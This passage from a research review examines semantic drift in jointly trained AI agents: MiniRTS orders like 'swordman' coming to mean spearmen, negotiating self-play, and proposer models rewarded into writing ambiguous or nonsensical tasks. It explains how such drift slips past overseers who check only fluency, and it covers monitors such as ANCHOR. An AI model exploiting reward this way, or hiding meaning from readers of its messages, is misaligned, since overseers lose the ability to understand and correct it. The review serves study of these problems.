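score = *p*(target | sentence, both pictures) × *p*(sentence | target).

The first factor is the component's predicted probability that a listener would choose the right picture. The second is the captioning model's probability for the sentence. Suppose "Jenny is smiling" has probability 0.4 as a caption but is true of both pictures, so a listener would choose correctly half the time. Its score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. "Jenny is holding a pie" has probability 0.25, but only one picture contains a pie, and the predicted chance of success is 0.9. Its score is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225,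 so it is selected.

Each speaker trained together with a listener. Lazaridou and colleagues then tested the speakers with people, collecting 400 human choices for each. These are the results for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time:

| Speaker | Success with training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no task training | 77% | 78% |
| Reward changes the captioning model | 82% | 62% |
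| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reward plus continued training on human captions | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen model, simpler choice | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen model, choice that predicts the listener | 83% | 86% |

Training the captioning model on task reward always made the speaker less useful to people than it had been at the start. The KL penalty and the human captions reduced the damage but did not undo it. One sentence produced without a penalty was "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated many more times. Choosing among sentences from the frozen model was the only approach that did better than the original captioning model with human listeners. A speaker that picked the most distinctive human-written caption scored 87 percent, and the version of this approach that predicts the listener's behavior did almost as well.

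Semantic drift can occur even when the model that writes the sentences is frozen. The simpler of the two frozen-model speakers wrote "the tent is in the tree". The captioning model sometimes makes mistakes, and a component that learns from reward can pick a mistaken sentence if the listener has learned to respond to it correctly.

In another experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions written by people, so every message was fluent and true. The speaker and listener could still develop a private understanding. As reward was allowed to change more of the system, including the networks that process the pictures, success with the training partner rose from 88 to 96 percent, while success with people fell from 92 to 88 percent. The example of pragmatic drift, "Mike has a hat", comes from this experiment.

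Training with a frozen listener helped some speakers. When paired with people, the simpler frozen-model speaker improved from 81 to 86 percent, and the speaker with the KL penalty improved from 69 to 75 percent. The speaker that kept training on human captions did slightly worse.

Selection limits the speaker to messages that the frozen model suggests. A captioning model that has seen the target picture produces relevant sentences, but Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results from a more general language model whose suggestions may not suit the situation. An agent that chose its goals this way could only have goals that the frozen model was already fairly likely to write.

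### Self-play with a larger model

These experiments used small models, and most had seen only a narrow selection of human text. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) returned to the game with books, hats and balls, using GPT-3.5, a general language model. The researchers mostly gave it no example negotiations and no penalty for leaving English. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model to imitate the conversations that scored above average.

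They varied how much each player cared about the other's result. If the players' shares are worth X and Y, the first player's reward is X + *λ*Y. With *λ* = 0, the players care only about their own share, as in the original game. With *λ* = 1, they cooperate fully, and with *λ* = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. In the first two versions, 60 people played a total of 1,175 games against the models.

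| Game | Maximum score | Score with a copy of itself | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 19 | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Self-play therefore made the model much better at playing with people. A person has to understand an offer to accept it, so these scores are indirect evidence that the messages remained readable. The text also contained fewer errors. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to find messages and proposals that misstated an item's value, asked for objects that didn't exist or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share with such errors fell from 27 to 6 percent in the original game and from 24 to 4 percent in the cooperative one.

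Before training, however, the model reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself in only 7 percent of games, and it often invented objects or broke the rules. Nearly all of the later gain came from completing more games, as self-play taught the model to follow the rules. It did not teach the model to bargain better, since further training did not raise scores in the games with people that ended in a deal in the original version.

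In the original game, conversations became shorter and used fewer different words. In the cooperative game they became much longer, perhaps because sharing every detail helps both players. People sometimes didn't finish reading the longest messages and then entered proposals that failed. The length made these messages harder to use, even if each sentence was clear.

Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to adapt to each other, or that better language models resist drift. The training method may also have helped prevent drift. Like the student in seeded iterated learning, the model learned by imitating whole texts, and a private code could spread only if GPT-3.5 first happened to write it in a successful game. Still, scores with people in the cooperative game peaked and began to fall before the tenth round. Models that had first trained on example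 negotiations peaked after one or two rounds of self-play, and in one case the score with people dropped from 5.8 to 3.6 in the third round.

In the fully competitive game, self-play made the models better at reaching agreements with their own copies, but they did not improve against GPT-4, and early tests suggested that they would routinely fail to reach agreements with people. Players with completely opposed interests have little reason to tell each other anything useful, so these failures do not necessarily mean that the models' messages had become unreadable.

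## Subgoals in a strategy game: readable sentences whose meaning changes

In the strategy game MiniRTS, an agent writes itself short orders in English, such as "attack with dragon", then tries to carry them out. These orders are subgoals, so the evidence concerns goal descriptions themselves, although engineers set the overall goal of winning. Jacob and colleagues trained such agents by reinforcement learning and found that some orders changed meaning while their wording stayed the same.

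### Orders from a fixed list

The game and the agent's design come from *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019). A player gathers resources, constructs buildings, produces units such as swordmen, archers and dragons, and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. One of the agent's modules, the instructor, issues an order based on the state of the game. A second, the executor, uses the order to choose an action for every unit.

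Both modules first learned by imitating pairs of people who had played against simple programs, with one person writing orders and the other carrying them out. Their 5,392 games supplied 76,045 orders with matching actions, so the modules started out using words with their human meanings. Jacob and colleagues then trained the two modules together, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The reward did not depend on whether the executor followed the order.

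The instructor scores the 500 orders that people used most often and chooses one, so its grammar can't decay and only the meaning can drift. Jacob and colleagues restricted it for this reason, and note that an instructor free to write anything might also lose its grammar. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (2021) lists such restricted language as a limitation of early work in this area.

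### How reward can lead to swapped meanings

Jacob and colleagues explain the drift with the game of triangles, squares and coloured buttons, where *q* is the instructor's probability of naming the right colour and *r* the executor's probability of following the words literally. Training moves each probability in the direction that raises the expected reward. Apart from a constant factor that affects only the speed, the rates of change are

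d*q*/d*t* = *r* − ½ and d*r*/d*t* = *q* − ½.

Each module therefore adapts to how the other usually behaves. If the executor usually follows the literal instruction, the instructor gets more reward by naming the right colour. If the instructor usually names the wrong colour, the executor gets more reward by doing the opposite of the literal instruction.

Suppose that the executor starts at 0.7, because it has learned from people, and the instructor starts at 0.2. Solving the equations gives the following course of training:

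| Time | Instructor names the right colour (*q*) | Executor follows the words (*r*) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The instructor improves at first, but the executor gives up the literal meaning faster than the instructor learns it. Once *r* falls below ½, the instructor does better by naming the wrong colour, and both probabilities drop to 0, so "push red" now means "push blue". The reward rises throughout and ends at its maximum, so the training curve looks healthy.

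The outcome depends on the sum of the two starting values. Adding the equations shows that *q* + *r* − 1 grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it never changes sign. Both probabilities therefore go to 1 if the sum starts above 1, and to 0 if it starts below 1. Here the sum is 0.9. If the instructor had started at 0.4, the sum would have been 1.1 and the words would have kept their meaning. If instructors' starting values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and executors' between ½ and 1, a quarter of the pairs would end up with swapped meanings.

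### Two opposite tasks with one executor

The proposed remedy is to train on several tasks at once. In the simplest version, a second task swaps the correct buttons, so that the blue button is correct for a triangle and the red one for a square. Each task has its own instructor, but both instructors send their messages to the same executor.

Let *a* be the probability that the first instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, and let *b* be the same probability for the second instructor. The first instructor should end at 1 and the second at 0. If both tasks count equally, the rates are

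d*a*/d*t* = ½(*r* − ½), d*b*/d*t* = −½(*r* − ½) and d*r*/d*t* = ½(*a* − *b*).

Suppose the executor starts at 0.7 again and both instructors start at 0.2. The first instructor names the right colour only 20 percent of the time, which pushes the executor away from the literal meaning. The second behaves the same way but has the opposite task, so it names the right colour 80 percent of the time and pushes the executor back toward the literal meaning equally hard. The two effects cancel, so the executor stays at 0.7 for a moment.

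Meanwhile, both instructors adapt to an executor that mostly follows the words, so *a* rises and *b* falls. This makes *a* − *b* positive, which raises *r*. The changes reinforce one another until all three modules use the words literally. Jacob and colleagues prove that this always happens if the executor starts above ½ and the two instructors start with the same value.

The protection depends heavily on that equal start. Two instructors with identical habits and opposite tasks name the right colour half the time on average, whatever their habits are. If they start with different habits, both can be mostly wrong. For an executor at 0.7, the meanings swap under the same equations when the instructors' average accuracy is below about 36 percent. A single instructor causes the swap when its accuracy is below 30 percent, so adding a second task doesn't help if both start out badly.

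The proof also assumes that each module has a single parameter and that the tasks are exact opposites. In MiniRTS, the instructors do start as identical copies of the one trained by imitation, but the modules have millions of parameters and the tasks overlap.

### Results in the game

Jacob and colleagues made each MiniRTS task a variant of the game with different attack multipliers, which determine how much damage one kind of unit does to another. Under the original rules, for example, cavalry are especially effective against swordmen, and only archers and dragons can hurt dragons. Changing the multipliers changes which army works best. Each variant had its own instructor, but all the variants shared one executor.

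The table shows the win rates under the original rules. The multitask agent trained on the original game and two variants. For the last column, the researchers tripled the number of training games per variant.

| Training | Win rate | With triple training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3% | – |
| Joint training on the original game | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| Joint training on three variants | 76.5% | 90.6% |

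Jacob and colleagues tested whether the words had kept their meaning by replacing the instructor with the one trained only by imitation, which still used the orders as people do. An executor that has drifted should carry out these orders incorrectly and lose more often.

| Executor, paired with the imitation-trained instructor | Win rate | With triple training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original game | 48.4% | 59.2% |
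| Trained on three variants | 60.7% | 67.2% |

The multitask executor also did better in three tests with instructors that had learned other variants of the game and had never adapted to this executor. It won between 73 and 88 percent of its games, against 58 to 75 percent for the executor trained on one game. The wins depended on the orders as well as the executor's skill. In one variant, the multitask executor won 88 percent of games with an instructor trained for that variant, but only 33 percent with one that gave random orders.

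Part of the multitask advantage may come from practice. The shared executor played the same number of games in each of three variants, so it had three times as much experience in total. When a single-game executor also gets triple training, the shared executor's lead with the imitation-trained instructor shrinks from 12 points to 1.5. With their own instructors, this single-game executor won 87 percent of games and the shared executor won 77 percent. The single-game executor still did slightly worse with the unfamiliar instructor, so more of its skill evidently depended on the instructor it trained with.

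The drop after a swap is an imperfect measure of drift, because the imitation-trained instructor also chooses worse strategies. A better comparison keeps that instructor fixed and changes only the executor. The original executor won 30 percent of games with this instructor, and the jointly trained one won 48 percent. Joint training therefore made the executor better at winning with human-style orders, even though it had stopped following some of them literally.

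### Why "swordman" came to mean spearmen

The second test compared words with actions directly. Jacob and colleagues gave each executor randomly chosen orders and kept the cases in which the order named a unit to produce and the executor produced a unit of any kind. For each unit name, they calculated how often the executor produced each kind of unit. They then added up, across all the names, the probabilities of producing a unit other than the one named. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on the original game and 1.98 for the multitask executor.

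If the total covers peasants and the five kinds of fighting unit, its maximum is 6, so the wrong unit appeared about half the time with one executor and a third of the time with the other. Training on several variants reduced the mismatch, but much of it remained. The comparison includes no total for the executor before reinforcement learning, so some of the mismatch may have come from imperfect imitation.

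Some words changed meaning more than others, and "swordman" shifted towards meaning "spearman". Jacob and colleagues suggest that this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. An executor that mistakenly produces spearmen in response to "swordman" wins a little more often, so training reinforces the mistake. The agent could have made the same improvement by learning to order spearmen, but a useful misreading earns the same reward as a better order.

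This differs from the two-button game, where the swapped code and the literal one eventually earn the same reward. In the strategy game, the literal meaning was slightly worse from the start, so even a well-trained instructor and executor would have had a reason to stop using it.

The variants may have weakened this pressure. In one of the two variants that the multitask agent trained on, swordmen and spearmen swap the attack multipliers they have in the original game. If the advantage of spearmen comes from these multipliers, a misreading that helps in one variant hurts in the other. Training on tasks that all favoured spearmen would presumably weaken the pressure less.

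### What an overseer would have to check

An overseer who read the agent's orders would see "create swordman", which a person wrote and any newcomer understands. Every order would pass a fluency check, because they all come from the same list of 500. To detect a change in meaning, the overseer would have to check whether swordmen appear after the order.

Both tests that revealed the drift have practical requirements. A partner swap needs another instructor or executor that still uses the words in their human sense, so someone has to keep a copy from before joint training. Comparing words with actions needs orders whose results can be checked, which is simple for "create swordman" but harder for an order to play more aggressively. A mismatch can also occur without drift, for example when the executor makes an occasional mistake.

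*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a regular audit. Two agents judge whether a word applies to each of a sample of events. The word passes if a cautious upper estimate of how often they contradict each other is within a set limit. The test uses an upper estimate to allow for small samples. Decisions that require agreement may use only words that pass. With 100 comparisons, a limit of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, a word with one contradiction passes, with an upper estimate of 4.4 percent, and a word with two fails, at 5.9 percent. The agents repeat the test at intervals to catch words whose meaning has changed.

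Schoenegger and colleagues tried this on two copies of a small language model that they had trained to apply six content-moderation labels differently. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Restricting the copies to those two labels cut their disagreement from 5.3 to 2.6 percent, but left them without the other four.

Two agents can agree on a meaning that a person would not share. If an instructor and executor both took "push blue" to mean the red button, this audit would find no contradiction. The audit would protect readability only if one of the two judges were a person or a model that had no part in the training. It also tests single words, so it could miss a disagreement about "high-risk" even when the agents agree on "high" and "risk".

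### Planners and executors built on language models

The MiniRTS modules had fewer than 3 million parameters each and had learned their words from one game. Language models have far broader knowledge of word meanings, and models from different companies start out with much the same English. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) paired two of them in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points when it played all the roles, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, whereas reinforcement-learning agents usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners. But the result only covers models that had not trained together on the game.

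No published study appears to have repeated the partner swap after jointly training a language-model planner and executor. The closest experiment is in *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), where one model writes a plan for a mathematics problem and another follows it to solve the problem. Like the MiniRTS subgoals, these plans are instructions for tasks that people set.

In the standard version, the planner's reward was the solver's average accuracy, with a penalty for putting a formatted answer in the plan. In another version, the planner's reward was higher when the solver gave the same answer repeatedly, whether or not it was correct. The planner then wrote more detailed plans and often included the final answer. The solver began to check the plan instead of carrying it out, and a typical checking sentence became 30 times as common. The text was still ordinary English, but the planner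 now often labelled a solution as a plan. An overseer could notice this change by reading the text, but could not notice the change in "swordman" that way.

Wan and colleagues let the planner choose between breaking a problem down, rewriting it and leaving it alone. With models of 1 billion parameters, the planner soon left every problem alone, which avoided penalties for bad formatting. When the planner and solver exchanged several messages, some settings led to massive repetition or empty replies. The researchers had removed the KL penalty in those runs, but they don't say how much this contributed to the failures.

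Many developers avoid joint training. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, finds that the most common approach is to train the model that hands out the work and freeze the models that carry it out. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes such a system and attributes the choice to the instability of joint training and the difficulty of telling which model deserves credit for a result. Freezing the executor also protects the meaning of words, though neither reason concerns this. In the two-button game, when the executor is fixed at 0.7, the instructor's accuracy rises steadily to 1, but the expected reward never exceeds 0.7 because the executor still makes mistakes.

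Freezing the executor may sacrifice little performance when it is already competent. In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained only the planner of an agent that operates websites and raised its average success rate from 27 to 35 percent. A separate model set the reward after reading both the plans and the results, which gave the planner some incentive to keep the plans coherent. A planner can still learn to exploit a frozen executor's quirks, as the negotiating agent did with "I agree".

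Training the two sides in turns gives less protection than freezing one permanently. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains the executor with the planner frozen, then the planner with the executor frozen. In the two-button game, this order would matter. With the starting values of 0.7 and 0.2, an executor that trained first would learn to reverse the instructor's words, and the instructor would then adapt to the reversal. If the instructor trained first, both would end up using the words literally. A language model that already writes sensible plans is a much better starting point than an instructor at 0.2, so training the executor first may do little harm in practice.

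Evaluations rarely look for such changes. Zhang notes that most tests of multi-agent systems report only whether the task succeeded. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, point out that task success alone can't distinguish a bad plan from a good plan the agent didn't follow. They had the model declare one of four planning methods, and a fixed program then passed the task to an executor built for that method. This greatly reduced the gap between declared and executed plans, but only for the choice of method, and four methods are a much smaller vocabulary than 500 orders.

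*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) shows that a separate measure of meaning can catch errors that a count of solved problems would record as successes. It trains language models by reinforcement learning to translate tasks into a formal planning language, which a solver program then works on. The solver found a plan for 70.8 percent of the translations, but only 66.3 percent of all translations were both solvable and faithful to the original task. About one in sixteen of the solved problems was therefore not the one the person had posed. Some of the errors weakened the goal, which makes a problem easier to solve.

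## Language Self-Play and R-Few: models trained to write their own tasks

In the previous section, people set the aims that the planners and executors worked towards. In self-play on tasks, a proposer invents the task, a solver attempts it, and training updates the proposer's weights based on how the solver did. These tasks are fairly direct examples of goal descriptions, especially when one model plays both roles. Most of the studies, however, measured the solver's progress and included little analysis of how the tasks were worded.

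### A reward for tasks that go badly

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both proposer and solver. A special prompt puts the model in the proposer's role. It asks for an input that will stress-test another agent, and allows the input to be easy, hard "or simply noisy". No human-written tasks enter the training. One round works as follows:

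1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. The solver writes several answers to each task.
3. A reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer, scores them all. The average score for task *q* is V(*q*).
4. The solver learns to favour answers that beat the average for their task. The proposer's reward is −V(*q*), so it learns to favour tasks on which the solver did worse than usual.

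Suppose three tasks have average scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The batch average is 0.6, so training makes the first task less likely by an amount proportional to 0.3, leaves the second unchanged and makes the third more likely by the same amount. The third task gets the same reward whether it requires harder thinking or is so badly worded that nobody could answer it well.

Kuba and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, with the original model as the reference. The proposer maximizes the average of

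−V(*q*) − *β* log [π(*q*)/π_ref(*q*)],

where π(*q*) is the probability that the proposer writes the task, π_ref(*q*) is the probability that the reference model does, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. According to Kuba and colleagues, the penalty stops the proposer from mindlessly producing adversarial strings that have no meaning.

How well the KL penalty works depends on its coefficient, *β*. With unlimited training, the best proposer would write each task with a probability proportional to π_ref(*q*) × exp(−V(*q*)/*β*). Suppose the reference model is a billion times as likely to write a certain clear task as a certain meaningless string, but the string earns the proposer one point more. At *β* = 0.1, the extra point multiplies the string's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the clear task remains far more likely. At *β* = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and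 the clear task is only about twice as likely. At *β* = 0.01, the string is far more likely. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real training stops long before this optimum and often rescales the rewards, but they show that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent meaningless tasks.

The penalty also does little against a task that is fluent but absurd, because the reference model may find such a task quite probable.

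### Nonsense and the seven-point quality score

Some runs eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call adversarial nonsense. They give no example of a nonsensical task, and the only pattern they describe is in the solver's answers. With an earlier reward model, the solver learned to respond to most tasks in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

Their remedy was a second reward. The reference model reads each task with its answer and awards up to seven points, one per criterion. Four of the criteria concern clarity:

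- A reader can clearly identify the task from the instruction.
- The instruction is clear, specific and well structured.
- The user will be able to understand the answer.
- The answer is clearly written, concise, well organized and helpful.

Only the first two criteria on the list are about the task text. The other three are about whether the answer addresses a significant part of the question, covers the core of the question usefully, and has a form and style the user would like.

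The solver receives this score on top of its ordinary reward. The proposer receives the average score over all answers to its task, V_Q(*q*), so its reward becomes −V(*q*) + V_Q(*q*). A confusing task now loses up to two points directly, and probably more because answers to it tend to be worse. The judge's weights are frozen, so its standards don't drift during training, but it is a 3-billion-parameter model grading text from a closely related model and may overlook faults they share.

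With the quality score in place, Kuba and colleagues found they could continue training "effectively, indefinitely". They don't report how the score for the two task criteria changed over time, and their printed tasks stop at 1,500 iterations. In a longer run of a different system, Self-Guided Self-Play, formal problem statements became convoluted.

### From Montessori schools to a scuba-tank submarine

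The paper includes one task from each of three points in training. After 500 iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student-led projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres using the air in a 12-litre scuba tank and surfaces by itself after 20 minutes. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language that combines Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters and with no external dependencies.

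All three tasks are grammatical, and a newcomer can tell what each one requires. The later two are unrealistic, and the solver's responses noted this before answering them. Its submarine design gave the pressure at a depth of 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but the true figure is about 11 times. Adding constraints is an easy way to make a task harder while keeping every sentence fluent.

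The wording also has a small fault. The submarine task begins "Follow these steps" and the programming task begins "Follow the instructions", but neither contains any steps or instructions. A reader can ignore this, like the clumsy "go right top" in IMAGINE. Three examples chosen by the researchers can't show whether such faults became more common.

### Why the win rates say little about readability

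Kuba and colleagues evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the untrained model.

| Training | Win rate from the original model | Win rate after a first stage on human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
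| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

A win rate of about 40 percent is an improvement here because ties count separately. Kuba and colleagues set the baseline by giving the original model equal chances of a win, a tie and a loss against itself, so the baseline win rate is one third.

Self-play thus did almost as well as training on human-written tasks, and better when used as a second stage. But GPT-4o graded only answers to the benchmark's instructions, none of which came from the proposer. The scores therefore don't measure how readable the proposer's tasks were, since a solver could improve by practising on strange tasks or fail to improve on clear ones.

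The quality score raised the overall win rate slightly in the first experiment and by 3 points in the second, but there was a loss on Koala, a part of the benchmark made up of typical user requests. Kuba and colleagues think this is probably because their method steers the proposer towards a structured, orderly style. Rewarding that style may leave a model less prepared for the messier instructions that people write.

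### When ambiguity looks like difficulty

A proposer that earns more whenever the solver fails has an incentive to ask for the impossible. Many other systems reward medium difficulty instead. One of them is R-Zero, which has no answer key. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the proposer's reward as

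1 − 2|*p* − ½| − *λ* × repetition penalty,

where *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one. Without repetition, the reward is 1 when half the answers match and 0 when all of them do.

This removes the incentive for hopeless questions but creates one for ambiguous questions. Take "Mia buys two notebooks for 3 dollars. How much do four cost?" If every answer is 6 dollars, the proposer earns nothing. If half the answers are 12 dollars, because they assume each notebook costs 3, the proposer earns the maximum, so a clearer sentence would lower its reward. In the sender-receiver games, reward did not depend on the wording, but here wording that people would find unclear can increase it.

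Majority voting can also change what a symbol means. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on arithmetic problems it wrote itself. The proposer earned a point unless the solver's answers all agreed or all differed. Its problems went from "563 + 247 − 189" at the start to "384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111" at step 20. The second problem equals about 235.7, but the printed solution drops the fraction after dividing and gives 235. If most of the sampled answers did the same, the vote would reward the solver for giving "÷" a new meaning, division that discards the remainder. One sample can't show that this happened. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce consistent errors and that it has no safeguard to keep questions reasonable, safe, relevant or interesting.

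### R-Few: human examples in the proposer's prompt

R-Few, from Tencent, adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero. Yu and colleagues randomly sampled 1 or 5 percent (about 2,300 or 11,600 items) of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of these examples. With zero examples, the proposer works as in R-Zero and can explore freely. The prompt also encourages the proposer to brainstorm and not be limited by the examples.

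The solver also trains on the human items, along with the proposer's questions, if it gets them right between 30 and 70 percent of the time. The researchers first gave the proposer a short round of supervised training because the base model sometimes ignored the required format when the prompt was long.

The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

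| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, a twentieth of the human data was enough to match training on all of it. An anchor of this kind therefore seems to improve performance, though the comparison with R-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the examples in the prompt, because R-Few also differs in the solver's human data, the selection of questions and the preliminary training.

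The ablations have the same gap, because the researchers removed other components one at a time but never removed only the human examples from the proposer's prompt. The full 8B system averaged 71.0 in mathematics and 38.9 in general reasoning. Without training the proposer, the scores were 68.0 and 37.4. (The paper's text gives smaller losses for this case, which match the table's row for removing the preliminary training.) Removing the preliminary training or the selection by difficulty lowered the scores by about 2 points in mathematics and 1 in general reasoning.

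It is also unclear whether the proposer was rewarded for staying close to human questions. The text describes an Align term that measures how similar a new question is to the human data and is supposed to prevent semantic drift. The printed reward formula and algorithm omit this term. Both include the difficulty reward and the repetition penalty, and the algorithm adds only a penalty for invalid questions. If the experiments followed the formula, the human examples influenced the proposer only by giving it something to imitate.

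### Longer questions in R-Zero, stable ones in R-Few

Yu and colleagues tracked the diversity and length of the questions during training. In R-Zero, diversity, measured by how many different two-word sequences the questions contain, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer texts naturally contain more different word pairs. In R-Few, both diversity and length stayed roughly constant.

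The questions became harder in both systems. The researchers measured difficulty by how often the untrained 8B model answered incorrectly, using Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as the correct ones. They argue that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly through verbosity, and R-Few's through deeper reasoning.

The growing length is good evidence of structural drift in R-Zero, but none of the three measures shows whether a person could understand the questions. Questions can be short and varied in wording and still lack a condition that the solver needs. They would also count as difficult, because the untrained model would often interpret them differently than Gemini does.

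In a later position paper, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at how examples affect a proposer. They had models write 1,000 tasks each, with or without human-written seed tasks. Tasks written with seeds were closer in meaning to the human ones, though again this doesn't show that they were clear, and they usually covered more ground. The paper also warns that self-play can amplify biases in the seeds, and that such failures don't show up immediately in test scores.

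### Counting invalid questions

The most direct evidence comes from *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies why R-Zero gets worse when it runs for many rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol judged the validity of 200 randomly sampled questions from each of five rounds. A question was invalid if, for example, its terms were ambiguous, a condition was missing or its assumptions contradicted each other.

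The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only the questions on which the solver's answers agree moderately, and in round five just 27.6 percent of the questions it kept were valid. The filter thus made the training data worse, as one would expect if ambiguous questions split the solver's answers.

To test whether the faults affected training, Li and colleagues compared two sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second set while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The solver averaged 49.9 on seven mathematics tests after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the original.

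The questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5 percent of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, and it split the largest type into 22 groups, so the proposer could keep producing much the same question in different words. An overseer skimming the list would also have difficulty seeing how few distinct tasks it contained.

Their own method, R-Quest, changes the proposer's reward. The solver first learns from labelled examples to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed. During self-play, it tries each new question nine times. If more than half of its answers are "INVALID", the proposer gets a negative reward. Otherwise, the proposer earns the usual reward for medium difficulty, but only if a frozen copy of the base model finds that none of eight other questions from the batch has the same structure. A question passes this check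 about 43 percent of the time when a tenth of the batch shares its structure, and about 6 percent of the time when three tenths do.

After ten rounds with a 4B model, R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the untrained model in mathematics, and R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. R-Zero's score had peaked in round three, so a short experiment would have missed the collapse.

Validity overlaps with readability but doesn't guarantee it, because a long, tangled question can still have exactly one correct answer. The verdicts also came from a language model, not people. R-Quest's judge is the solver itself, so it could in principle come to accept a phrase that has meaning only for it and the proposer. Li and colleagues mix some of the original labelled examples into every round to preserve the solver's judgement, which should make this less likely.

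Systems that generate questions about images have similar problems. *RISE* (2026) reports that rewarding difficulty alone produced ambiguous or unverifiable questions, many of them about estimating quantities. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Spots to Gains*, argue that earlier systems favor superficial complexity, which makes the quality of their data unstable. Their own system uses a separate agent to reject questions that are incomplete or have no checkable answer. In medicine, *CasePlay* (2026) found a mismatch between difficulty and quality among questions that the solver answered correctly half the time.

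### Leaving the proposer untrained

Designers could avoid the incentive for ambiguity by not training the proposer. In R-Few, this lowered scores by 3 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared updating the proposer every five steps with never updating it. Accuracy was 94.8 percent with updates and 93.4 without them in multiplication, 60.0 and 56.3 in algebra, and 39.1 and 34.3 in programming. The difference in multiplication is small enough to be due to chance.

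These losses are modest, but the protection is incomplete. Chen and colleagues used the same weights for both roles, so training the solver also changes the proposer. Even a fully frozen proposer writes some ambiguous questions, and a filter for medium difficulty would still select them. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) also tried leaving out the proposer's updates in Absolute Zero, a system that writes programming tasks. The model's output stayed more varied, but the study didn't examine how readable the tasks were.

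### ANCHOR: an outside supervisor

An outside model can also monitor the whole loop. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to R-Zero and Absolute Zero. The supervisor can comment on the proposed task, the solver's plan and reasoning, the output and the result of running it. It may point out faults but not supply solutions. A summary of its comments goes into the system prompt for the following steps.

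ANCHOR reduced the success rate of harmful requests on the 8B version of R-Zero from 12.8 to 7.9 percent. In a test with 41 cases, it also raised the share in which the model avoided a tempting but improper shortcut from 34.1 to 73.2 percent. Mathematics scores hardly changed, and programming scores fell by about 1 point.

None of these results measures the task text. The supervisor's checklist for tasks has a single item, detecting malicious intent or attempts to smuggle in instructions. One published log entry includes a comment from the supervisor that a task prompt is clear, but the rules don't require such comments, and Shi and colleagues don't count them. Switching off the task review lowered performance by an average of 5.2 percent across the programming, mathematics and safety measures, so the review evidently helps, but it is unknown whether it makes the tasks easier to read.

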